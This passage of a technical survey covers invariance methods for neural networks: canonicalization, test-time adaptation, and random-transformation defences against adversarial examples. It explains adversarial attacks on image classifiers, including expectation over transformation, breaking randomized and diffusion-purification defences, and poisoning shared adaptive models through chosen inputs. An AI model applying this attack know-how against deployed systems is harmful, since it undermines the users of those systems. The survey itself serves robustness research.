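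Dym and colleagues tested whether continuity improves accuracy by turning handwritten digits into clouds of 100 points in random order and training a small network with each method. Sorting the points from left to right, a discontinuous canonicalization, gave 85.6% accuracy. The two weighted frames gave about 75% with one randomly drawn pose per test input, about 86% with five, and 88.4% and 88.7% with 25. Averaging over 25 random orderings from the whole group gave 22.6%. With 25 poses, weighting was about 3 points more accurate than sorting but took 25 times the computation at test time. Each network was trained with its own method, so the experiment provides little evidence about adding weighted frames to a model that is already trained.

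### Full averages and maxima

Full group averaging avoids this problem because it uses the same orientations with the same weights for every input. If a small perturbation changes the model's output by at most 0.01 on each of the four rotated copies of a photograph, it changes the average by at most 0.01. Averaging over quarter-turns takes four runs of the model, but the average again includes orientations that the model handles badly. For large groups, one can average over a fixed random sample of transformations. The result is still continuous but only approximately invariant.

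*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* still searches for a good pose, but does so separately for each class. The method rotates the image to make the "dog" score as high as possible, then does the same for "cat" and every other class, and predicts the class with the highest maximum score.

The maximum "dog" score can't jump, even when the pose that achieves it does. Suppose the "dog" scores of two similar inputs, x and x′, differ by less than ε in every pose. In the best pose for x, x′ scores more than x's maximum minus ε, so the maximum for x′ must also be more than that. The same argument works with x and x′ swapped, so the two maxima differ by less than ε. When two poses tie for the best score, switching between them doesn't change the maximum. In the two-point example, the greatest height b can reach by rotation is its distance from the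 origin, which is 1 on both sides of the old jump.

The theorem requires that a maximum exists and that the scores vary continuously in all poses at once, meaning that a single limit on the size of the input change keeps the change in score small in every pose. Both conditions hold for a continuous network and rotations of points inside a ball. The theory covers classification but not regression, which has no score to maximise. The method also has to solve one search problem per class.

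The implementation also departs from the theorem. For point clouds, it tries 50 random rotations and improves the best one with a few steps of gradient descent. Two starting rotations with equal scores can lead to different final scores, so the prediction can still jump slightly.

On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes in 40 categories, the method reached 81.1% with one standard network and 91.6% with another, compared with 79.7% and 90.0% for Kaba and colleagues' learned canonicalizer. These networks were trained with the search in place. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuity either, because the two methods also choose different poses.

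### Sampling the pose at random

A third approach replaces the single best pose with a probability distribution. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* assumes that an unknown transformation g has altered a typical input, and gives each possible g a probability proportional to exp(−E(g⁻¹x)), where E is the energy. If four quarter-turns have energies 7, 2, 5 and 6, the second has a probability of 93%. If two turns have energies 2.0 and 2.1 and the others are much higher, the probabilities are about 52.5% and 47.5%. A perturbation that swaps these two energies changes each probability by only about 5 percentage points, whereas a method that picks the lowest energy would switch from one turn to the other.

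Sampling g guarantees equivariance in distribution. Rotating the input rotates the distribution over g with it, so the model receives each canonical version with the same probability as before. Two runs can still give different predictions, but averaging the predictions over the full distribution removes this randomness. For a finite group, the result is a weighted frame, which is continuous if the energy and the model are.

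Sampling is difficult for continuous groups because an energy computed by a neural network has many small dips. The paper's method, Transformation-Inverting Energy Diffusion (TIED), starts from a random transformation and improves it step by step, usually in 50 steps. Each step generates 2 to 10 random variations of the current transformation, uses the gradients of their energies to estimate a direction, and moves in that direction with some added noise. The variations are large at first, which smooths out the small dips, and become smaller as the search settles. Every step stays within the group, so the result is always an exact transformation of the input.

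In practice, TIED draws 64 samples and keeps the one with the lowest energy. This preserves equivariance in distribution but removes most of the smoothing. In the example with probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%, the chance that 64 independent samples all miss the lower-energy turn is about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The method would therefore switch turns almost as abruptly as one that always takes the minimum.

In the experiments, a network that classified 99.35% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly scored 55.5% after affine changes, which combine shifts, rotations, stretches and shears, and 88.0% after changes of perspective. The table shows its accuracy in per cent with three ways of searching for the inverse transformation. LieLAC is an earlier method that minimises the energy by gradient descent. The learned energy comes from a separate model trained on ordinary digits, and the other energy is the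 classifier's own confidence.

| Search method | Affine, learned energy | Affine, confidence | Perspective, learned energy | Perspective, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoCAL's search | 86.4 | 67.0 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| LieLAC | 94.4 | 73.8 | 97.4 | 85.9 |
| TIED | 97.0 | 82.6 | 97.4 | 89.8 |

With the learned energy, TIED also beat networks designed for these two groups, which scored 95.1% and 95.7%. But the choice of energy matters more than the choice of search. Replacing confidence with the learned energy adds 14 points to TIED's affine accuracy, while replacing LieLAC with TIED adds less than 3 when both use the learned energy. The learned energy requires training data. TIED took 36 to 50 minutes to process the 10,000 test images on one graphics processor, or up to 0.3 seconds per image.

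TIED also works for the non-compact symmetries of physical equations, which cannot be averaged over uniformly. A network that predicts how heat spreads along a line had an error of 0.011 on familiar inputs and 0.690 on inputs that a symmetry of the equation had moved outside the network's training range. TIED reduced the larger error to 0.043, and LieLAC reduced it to 0.066. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, TIED reduced the error from 0.867 to 0.178, and LieLAC nearly matched it at 0.187.

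### What a jump means for an attacker

In a continuous classifier, two classes' scores must become equal before the label changes, so an input with one clearly highest score has some margin within which no perturbation can change its label. A canonicalized classifier can lose this margin at a jump, where it could give "dog" a score of 0.9 on one side and "cat" a score of 0.9 on the other, with no intermediate scores.

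The theorems prove that such a failure is possible for some continuous model. They don't establish how many ordinary inputs are close enough to a jump for an attacker to reach it, or whether a given classifier's predicted label would change there.

Dym and colleagues measured a jump in a trained system, a public implementation of the learned canonicalizers of Kaba, Mondal and colleagues, trained on ModelNet40. They built a point cloud whose points all lie on one line through the origin. The canonicalizer builds its rotation from two vectors, which become almost parallel near such a cloud. For pairs of inputs close to this cloud, the canonicalizer's outputs differed by 111% of their size on average, compared with 0.002% for pairs near a random cloud. The final network's outputs differed by about 4% near the collinear cloud, compared with 0.09% near the random one.

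This confirms that jumps remain after training, but it isn't an attack. The cloud is artificial, the measurement doesn't show whether any label changed, and the downstream network removed most of the difference. An attacker would need to move a realistic shape across a jump and get a wrong label.

Removing every jump wouldn't stop attacks either. Ordinary neural networks are continuous, but small perturbations still fool them because their outputs can change very steeply. Security requires a limit on how fast the output changes, and Dym and colleagues leave open when frames can provide one. Adaptive canonicalization could even help an attacker, who needs to raise a wrong class's score in only one pose for the search to find it.

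## Updating a model on transformed copies of the test input

Test-time adaptation changes a model's parameters while the model is in use, whereas averaging and canonicalization leave them fixed. The version closest to group averaging adjusts the parameters before the model answers, to bring its predictions on transformed copies of the input closer together. This encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it. However, the transformations don't have to form a group or have inverses, so the copies can include crops.

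### One step of MEMO

MEMO makes altered copies of the test image, usually 64 for ImageNet models, by applying mixtures of simple image operations. It averages the model's class probabilities over the copies into one distribution p̄, then takes one gradient step to lower the entropy H(p̄) = −Σ p̄_c ln p̄_c, summed over the classes c. It then predicts on the original image with the updated parameters and restores the old ones.

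Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. If the model assigns probability 1 to "dog" for one copy and probability 1 to "cat" for another, each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average is 50–50 and has an entropy of 0.69. Averaging the predictions before computing entropy therefore penalises disagreement between copies as well as uncertainty in each prediction.

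For a small example, suppose there are only two classes, dog and cat, and one adjustable parameter b, which starts at 0 and is added to the "dog" score of every image. Three copies of a photograph get dog probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.611. The derivative of the entropy with respect to b is

−ln(0.7/0.3) × mean of p(1 − p) = −0.847 × 0.183 = −0.155,

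so raising b lowers the entropy. With a step size of 2, b becomes 0.31, the average rises to 0.754 and the entropy falls to 0.558. If the model gave the original photograph a dog probability of 0.45, its answer was "cat". The new b raises that probability to 0.53, and the answer becomes "dog". If the photograph shows a dog, the step has corrected an error.

Now suppose the photograph shows a cat, the copies get the same three probabilities, and the original gets a dog probability of 0.60. The update is the same as before because it doesn't use the label. It raises the dog probability to 0.67, so the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Like voting, the update helps when the copies favour the right class on the whole.

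Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) prove in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* that lowering the entropy of the average prediction doesn't always move a copy that disagrees with it towards agreement. Suppose the average gives dog 0.7, cat 0.2 and fox 0.1, but one copy gets 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39. The gradient for this copy depends mostly on the choice between cat and fox, because dog has almost no probability there. Cat is more probable than fox in the average, so the gradient pushes the copy's prediction further towards cat, even though the average favours dog.

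### How much of the gain comes from agreement

Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with plain averaging over the same kind of copies. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that the standard ResNet-50 misclassifies.

| Model and test set | Plain | Averaging | MEMO |
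|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, CIFAR-10.1 | 81.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 36.1 | 38.7 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Robust vision transformer, ImageNet-R | 47.7 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Robust vision transformer, ImageNet-A | 26.1 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images, ImageNet-A | 45.1 | 50.9 | 56.8 |

MEMO is clearly better than averaging in three of the six rows, and averaging is slightly better in two. The ResNet-50 comparison also favours MEMO because, separately from using the copies, MEMO adjusts the network's batch normalization to suit the test image where possible. Batch normalization rescales internal features using their mean and variance. Adjusting it alone raises ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 38.9%, more than half of MEMO's total gain.

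Zhang and colleagues also tested whether confidence helps without pressure to agree. They replaced the entropy of the copies' average prediction with the average of the copies' separate entropies, which rewards confidence on each copy even if the copies disagree. For the robust vision transformer on ImageNet-R, this kept 8.1 of the 8.5 points that MEMO gained. A related method that raised confidence on the original image alone gained only 1.4 points, so the copies still mattered. MEMO therefore seems to work mainly by making the model more confident on varied copies, and the explicit pressure to agree adds little.

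The procedure is slow. Zhang and colleagues' implementation took 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies. With four copies, it took 0.10 seconds and still achieved a significant part of the gain. Most of the time with 64 copies was spent creating them one after another, so creating them in parallel could make the procedure much faster.

### Two earlier methods and what they assumed

MEMO followed two methods that also adjust a model at test time but don't train it to make the same prediction on every copy. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used rotation in almost the opposite way, by having the network predict it. Their network has shared early layers and two branches, one that classifies the object and one that identifies which of the four quarter-turns was applied to the image. When a test image arrives,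 the method rotates it, compares the predicted angles with the known ones, and takes ten gradient steps on the shared layers before the network classifies the object. These steps need no object label, but the network must have learned both tasks during training, so the method doesn't work on an arbitrary finished model.

Getting better at the rotation task helps only if it also improves object recognition. Write L_m for the error on the main task, L_s for the error on the rotation task and η for the step size. After one small step on the rotation task, the main error is approximately

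L_m − η (∇L_m · ∇L_s).

Updating a model on a self-supervised task at test time reduces its error on the main task if the gradients of the two tasks point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove this for smooth convex errors. In their real networks, gradient alignment had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement across 75 corrupted test sets.

On CIFAR-10.1, learning the rotation task during training raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.3%, and the update steps at test time raised it to 84.1%. On video frames, the method did not improve results for airplanes. The rotation task was too easy on many of those frames because black margins revealed the rotation. It could also be impossible, because an airplane in the sky often has no obvious upright position.

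Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) works on models that had no such preparation, provided they have suitable normalization layers. It uses a batch of different test images rather than transformed copies of one image. It recomputes the normalization statistics from that batch and adjusts the layers' scales and shifts, which are less than 1% of the parameters, to make each prediction more confident. Tent keeps these changes when it moves on to the next batch. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet photographs, its error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the statistics alone. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

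*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the same trade-off between these two approaches. A method that prepares the model in training depends on a relevant extra task, while one that adapts an unprepared model depends on unreliable signals from the test data.

### Small batches, sorted classes and long streams

Tent's original tests used shuffled batches of images that all had the same corruption. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) removed these conditions one at a time in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Without adaptation, ResNet-50 scored 18.0% and the vision transformer 29.9%.

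| Test condition | ResNet-50, Tent | ResNet-50, MEMO | Transformer, Tent | Transformer, MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 0.1 | 23.9 | 47.7 | 39.1 |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | 2.3 | 23.9 | 16.5 | 39.1 |
| Images sorted by class | 2.1 | 24.0 | 47.3 | 39.1 |

The ResNet-50 in this table uses batch normalization, and the mean and variance of one image, or of a batch showing mostly one class, are poor estimates for the whole stream. The transformer avoids this problem by normalizing each image separately, and in two of the three conditions Tent beat MEMO on it by learning from earlier images. Tent can still fail on such models through collapse, in which the model assigns every image to the same class. Collapse can fully satisfy Tent's objective, which rewards confident predictions, and Niu and colleagues found that a few images with very large gradients can start it. Their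 method, SAR, ignores images with uncertain predictions and looks for parameters at which small changes have little effect. It scored between 56% and 58% with the transformer in all three conditions.

MEMO's results hardly vary because it restores the parameters after every image. Restoring them is also necessary, because when Zhang and colleagues let the changes accumulate in preliminary experiments, the model tended to give every image the same label with full confidence. But MEMO needs much more computation than Tent. On one graphics processor, MEMO took 15.6 hours to process 50,000 images, while Tent took under two minutes.

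Long deployment makes collapse more likely. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. On streams of medium difficulty, an unadapted ResNet-50 scored 17.3% and Tent scored 1.4%. Recomputing the normalization statistics for each batch, with no gradient steps, scored 27.9%. EATA, the best of the earlier methods, scored 35.4%, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. Some of these methods had safeguards against collapse, and several had looked stable on shorter benchmarks.

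To counter the decline, Press and colleagues restored the original parameters every 1,000 batches, which scored 38.9% with ResNet-50 and 50.2% with the transformer. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) gained another 2 to 3 points by resetting when the predictions drift instead of on a fixed schedule. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops just after each reset until the model has adapted again. It also found long-run decline on ImageNet-R and on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and paintings, so the problem isn't limited to artificial corruptions.

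### Choosing the settings without labels

Anyone deploying these methods has to choose a step size, and published results often don't explain how the researchers chose theirs. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways of choosing the settings without test labels. Picking the settings that give the lowest entropy, which is the quantity Tent minimises, selects collapsed models. On ImageNet-C, it gave Tent an accuracy of 1.5%, while the best settings gave 31.4%. Labels for 100 test images were usually enough to come within about one percentage point of the best result.

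MEMO was the least sensitive to this choice. With settings chosen without labels, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet. But on DomainNet, accuracy with even the best settings was 54.0%, below the unadapted model's 54.7%. These three datasets contain natural shifts, so results on them are better evidence of how MEMO would perform in ordinary use than results on images with added noise or blur.

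Other natural shifts also give mixed results. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) moved models between collections of face photographs gathered and labelled in different ways. Adaptation improved performance by up to 11.34%. Tent and SAR did best when the new photographs were clean, and other methods did best when the photographs were noisy or very different from the training data. These results can help someone choose a method only if they know the shift in advance.

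### Gradient steps and voting in 2026

Recent work mostly adapts CLIP. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) uses MEMO's objective but tunes only some tokens in the text that describes the classes. It also discards most of the copies, keeping only those on which CLIP is most confident. ZERO also keeps the confident copies, but it combines CLIP's predictions on them by vote, without a gradient step.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, ran more than 20 methods in one code base. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for some of them. The specialised datasets cover subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images.

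| Method | What it uses or changes | Natural shifts | Specialised datasets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| ZERO | vote over confident copies | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
| TPT | tokens in the text | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | one correction per class | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta | class frequencies in earlier images | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| DeYO | normalization layers | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

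No method is best in every case. Updating on transformed copies helps with natural shifts, but the copies can't provide information about unfamiliar classes, and methods that learn from earlier images do better on those. Adjusting the normalization layers works best for corruptions, which disturb an image's low-level statistics.

Extra gradient steps are a poor use of computation. On ImageNet-A, increasing the number of steps from one to 20 raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but made it take about 15 times as long. ZERO reached the same 56.1% without any gradient steps.

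Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the effect of each stage of this kind of method on ImageNet-A while holding the others fixed. Selecting the confident copies contributed 18.94 points, the way of combining them contributed 2.13, and the gradient step contributed −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also tried MEMO's step in 54 configurations, and it never improved the averaged prediction. MEMO takes its answer from the original image instead of the average, so this doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' results. It also doesn't show that every gradient step is useless, since TPS takes one and beats ZERO in all three columns of the table.

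If most of the improvement comes from selecting copies, it matters how well the method selects them. In 49% to 73% of the errors, the prediction for at least one copy was right but the averaged prediction was wrong. In these cases, ranking the copies by confidence was no better than chance at placing correct copies above incorrect ones. Selecting confident copies gave 20.2% accuracy for these images, compared with 17.2% for random selection and 84.0% for a selector with access to the labels.

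One cause is that the copies are crops, which may contain as little as 8% of the photograph. A crop that shows only background can still get a confident prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore ranked crops partly by how much of the image they contain, which is already known. This ranking did better than ranking by confidence alone on 14 of 15 datasets. Quarter-turns don't have this problem because every turned copy contains the whole object.

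### Training on transformed versions of a puzzle

Grid puzzles suit this method better, because their symmetries are exact and each test input comes with solved examples. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Rotating all the grids, reflecting them or consistently swapping their colours usually gives an equally valid puzzle, and the solver can undo the change exactly in its answer.

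Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, train a language model separately on each puzzle. They hide the answer in one example pair, train the model to predict it from the remaining pairs, and repeat this with other pairs and with transformed versions of the puzzle. The trained model then solves several transformed versions of the test question, and the method undoes the transformations and takes a vote among the answers. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way.

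Unlike MEMO's update, this one is based on errors measured against known answers, so becoming confidently wrong on the examples doesn't lower the training loss. Voting can only choose among answers the model already produces, while training on the examples can make it produce a right answer that it otherwise wouldn't. Akyürek and colleagues report that test-time training made models up to six times as accurate as models fine-tuned only in advance. The 53% score combines training and voting, so it doesn't show how much each adds.

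*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) makes more use of the transformed versions when choosing an answer. It scores each candidate by the probability the model gives it across several versions of the puzzle, which favours answers that the model finds likely in all of them. The full system, which also trains on the test puzzles, solved 71.6% of the public evaluation set. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, scored 87.5% on a separate set of ARC puzzles using a very large amount of computation. A high score on the original benchmark is therefore no longer evidence that a system needs this kind of training.

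### When one input changes the answer to another

A model with fixed parameters makes the same prediction for an image regardless of which other images it has processed. This remains true of methods that restore the parameters after every input, such as MEMO. If a method carries parameter changes over to later inputs, or computes statistics over a batch, one person's input can affect the prediction on someone else's.

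Keeping the updates from one test image to the next can greatly raise or lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues did this on corrupted ImageNet photographs, accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images, and for many corruptions it ended more than three times as high as without adaptation. When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting TPT between images, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%, because early mistakes changed the model and led to more mistakes.

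All these figures come from ordinary test images. Someone who can submit inputs to a shared model could choose ones that make its predictions worse for other users. This threat differs from the attacks on single images in Croce and colleagues' audit of test-time defences. Periodic resets limit the damage but don't prevent it. If the model is reset every 1,000 batches of 64 images, as in Press and colleagues' schedule, a harmful update could affect up to about 64,000 predictions before the next reset.

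## Random image transformations as a defence against attack

An attacker tunes a pixel perturbation to the exact image that the model will receive. If the model's owner randomly rotates, resizes or crops each image first, the perturbation no longer lines up with the model's input and may stop working. The defence requires only a model that tolerates the transformation. Invariance to rotation or resizing is meant to protect the model against a different threat, small pixel changes.

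### How the early defences fell

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes how the best-known random transformation defences worked and how attackers broke them. In 2018, Chuan Guo and colleagues cut 30 random patches from each image, classified every patch and took a majority vote. Xie and colleagues resized the image to a random width between 200 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger black frame. In the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked both defences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and reduced accuracy to 0%.

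Guo and colleagues also proposed JPEG compression, which includes a rounding step that blocks gradients. As with other steps that block gradients, an attacker can get around it by computing gradients as if the compression left the image unchanged.

The next step was to use more transformations. BaRT, which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019, has 25, including blurs, added noise and a swirl. For each image, it picks several at random and applies them in random order and at random strengths. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner broke it three years later with a more complicated attack. *DRIFT* (2025) also tested JPEG and BaRT against attackers who knew the defence, and both had close to zero robust accuracy on every network.

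### Averaging the attack over the randomness

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient to move every pixel value in the direction that raises the model's error, then trims any change that exceeds the size limit. If the defence rotates the image by a new random angle each time the model runs, the gradient also changes.

Expectation over transformation deals with this by averaging the gradient over several random draws. Write t_θ for the transformation with random setting θ, such as an angle, L for the error, y for the true label and α for the step size. One step is then

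x ← x + α · sign( (1/m) Σ ∇L(f(t_θ(x)), y) ),

where the sum runs over m random draws of θ. The attacker doesn't need to know which angle the defence will use, because the attack looks for a perturbation that does damage at most angles.

Gao and colleagues found that attackers often don't need the averaging. They defended an ImageNet classifier by rotating each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees, then attacked 1,000 images using at most 50 gradient computations per image. An attack with ten steps, each averaged over five angles, succeeded on 100% of the images, and so did an attack with 50 steps and one angle per step. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, both attacks succeeded on 99.0% of the images.

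They also repeated earlier attacks on five published defences without the averaging, with success rates between 96.1% and 100%. Two of the defences transform the input, and the other three change the network's activations or try to detect attacks. The attack on random cropping succeeded on 99.0% of images with 1,000 gradient computations instead of 30,000, and the attack on random resizing reached 100% with 200 instead of 30,000. Averaging is often unnecessary because each step uses a new random draw, so taking many small steps already averages over the randomness.

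Averaging gradients over several random draws helps the attack when there is more randomness. Against heavy random noise, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient computations per image succeeded on 40.3% of images when it averaged over ten draws and on 34.8% without averaging.

### Why invariance removes the protection

Gao and colleagues also give a general reason for these failures, which one can set out in four steps:

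1. A defended model is useful only if it is accurate on transformed versions of ordinary images.
2. To be accurate on them, it has to give t(x) the same label as x. Owners usually achieve this by training the model on transformed images.
3. If the model is invariant on every image, this includes attacked ones, so f(t(x + δ)) = f(x + δ).
4. Any perturbation that fools the model without the defence therefore also fools it with the defence.

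The argument is conclusive for exact invariance. If a model has only learned to tolerate the transformation, the third step does not necessarily follow from the second. Accuracy requires invariance only on ordinary images, and x + δ is not one. A model could classify a clean photograph of a dog correctly at every angle, yet label the attacked photograph "cat" when it is upright and "dog" when it is tilted. Random rotation would then defeat this perturbation. Gao and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that future defences should make predictions vary only on adversarial inputs. But the attacker can look for another perturbation that works at most angles, and the rotation experiment shows that such perturbations are easy to find.

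### A worked example with random noise

Gao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs x that are single numbers. The two classes follow normal distributions with variance 1, one centred at 1 and the other at −1. The undefended classifier assigns a class based on the sign of x, and the attacker can shift x by up to ε. The calculation here uses ε = 0.5.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The undefended classifier is right on Φ(1) = 0.84 of the inputs. An input is still classified correctly after the attack only if it lies more than 0.5 from the boundary on the correct side, which is true of Φ(0.5) = 0.69 of the inputs. The classifier therefore stays right on 0.69/0.84 = 0.82 of the inputs it classified correctly before the attack.

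The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ² = 1. The two classes are now centred at 0 and 2 with variance 2, but the classifier still divides them at 0. It correctly classifies half of the lower class and Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 of the upper class, or 0.71 overall. Under attack, these shares fall to Φ(−0.5/√2) = 0.36 and Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86, which average 0.61. The surviving share of correctly classified inputs is 0.61/0.71 = 0.86.

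Retraining moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the new centres. A majority vote over many random draws then cancels the noise and gives back the original classifier.

| Classifier | Right without attack | Survive, of those right | Survive, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Noise added | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Noise added, retrained | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
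| Retrained, with majority vote | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column of figures, where the noise helps and each step that restores accuracy reduces that benefit. In the last column, the noise instead loses 8 points of inputs that the undefended classifier would have classified correctly, and retraining and voting recover them.

The apparent gain comes from lost accuracy. The noise makes the classifier wrong on many inputs before any attack, and those inputs are not counted. A classifier that always answered "upper class" would be right on half the inputs, and no attack could change its answers, so it would score 100% by the middle measure. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the observed robustness to the errors that the defence introduces.

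### How far the theorem reaches

They prove that robustness strictly falls as the defended classifier becomes more invariant. The theorem applies only to this setting, with one-dimensional inputs, two normal distributions and added noise with mean 1 and variance 1. The classifier can regain invariance only by moving its boundary and then voting over very many draws.

The proof also sets ε = 1, which has an odd consequence. With the boundary at k, the share of all inputs that survive is

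½ [Φ((k − 1)/√2) + Φ((1 − k)/√2)] = ½,

whatever k is. The undefended and voting classifiers also keep exactly half of all inputs. The fall in robustness that the theorem describes is therefore entirely due to a rise in clean accuracy.

Noise can even help against a stronger attack. With ε = 2, the share of all inputs still classified correctly under attack is 0.16 with no defence, 0.29 with noise and 0.24 after retraining. This is hardly a useful defence, since always giving the same answer would be correct for 0.50 of inputs.

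The case against random transformations of real images therefore rests on experiments. The clearest one used up to six of BaRT's transformations on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Retraining on transformed images raised the defended model's clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose, to nearly 100%.

Random noise gives a less clear-cut result. An appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers before and after retraining on noisy images. The noise level is the standard deviation, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and the other figures are percentages.

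| Noise level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

Attacks succeed more often after retraining, as expected from the trade-off. But the lower success rate before retraining does not show real robustness. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, and an attacker can hardly influence the predictions of a model that barely responds to the image.

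After retraining, more than 80% of the attacks still fail at a noise level of 0.5. Robust accuracy could still be below 80%, because these attacks must produce one chosen label, which is harder than causing any error. Still, training with noise probably made the network itself less sensitive to small changes. Moving a boundary in the one-dimensional example can't have this effect. Certified voting over noisy copies relies on networks trained with noise.

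### Attackers with less access, and defences with more randomness

One reply is that real attackers often can't compute gradients because they see only a model's outputs. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues concede in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that random transformations make attacks without gradients harder, especially when the attacker can send only a few queries. The randomness hides whether a small change to the image has helped the attack.

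An attacker with more queries can average this out too. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested an attack that changes an image by trial and error, using only the model's scores, and sends each trial image up to ten times. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against random noise added to the input. The paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the output scores instead of changing the image, resisted the attack better.

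Another reply is that the randomness makes attacks take more work, even if it can't prevent them. *MOAT* (2026) makes this argument for random resizing, which it combines with a rounding step that blocks gradients to defend against attacks that slow down vision transformers. It acknowledges that too much randomness lowers accuracy on clean images, which limits how much the defender can add.

The amount of computation each side needs doesn't clearly favour the defender. Averaging over 30 draws makes an attack take 30 times as much computation, but the attacker does this only once for each image and can do it in advance. A highly random defence also needs many predictions to give a stable answer. Gao and colleagues used 500 per image in their main experiments, and a deployer would have to do the same for ordinary images.

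### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Generative purification is the most serious response because it tries to remove the attacker's perturbation. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation. A diffusion model, the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion, then reconstructs a clean-looking image in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

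Gao and colleagues expected their argument to apply to DiffPure. In their view, the noise reduces invariance and the denoising restores it, so perfect denoising would bring back the original vulnerability. This argument again assumes invariance on attacked images. An ideal purifier would defeat the attack by turning x + δ back into x, and it would leave ordinary images unchanged. Experiments are needed to show whether a real purifier comes close to this.

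These experiments are difficult because the attacker needs gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used an approximation and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this approximation, and *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced the figure to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, argues that even the improved attacks used too few steps or random draws.

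Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further errors in the software that earlier studies used to compute gradients. They corrected these errors and changed how they counted successful attacks. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19% when an attack counted as successful if any of ten random purifications led to a wrong label, and 39.45% when the label was chosen by majority vote over the ten.

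The vote is a real improvement but not a strong result. In a comparison in *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), networks trained on attacked images kept about 65% accuracy on the same dataset with the same limit on attack size, although the networks and attacks were different.

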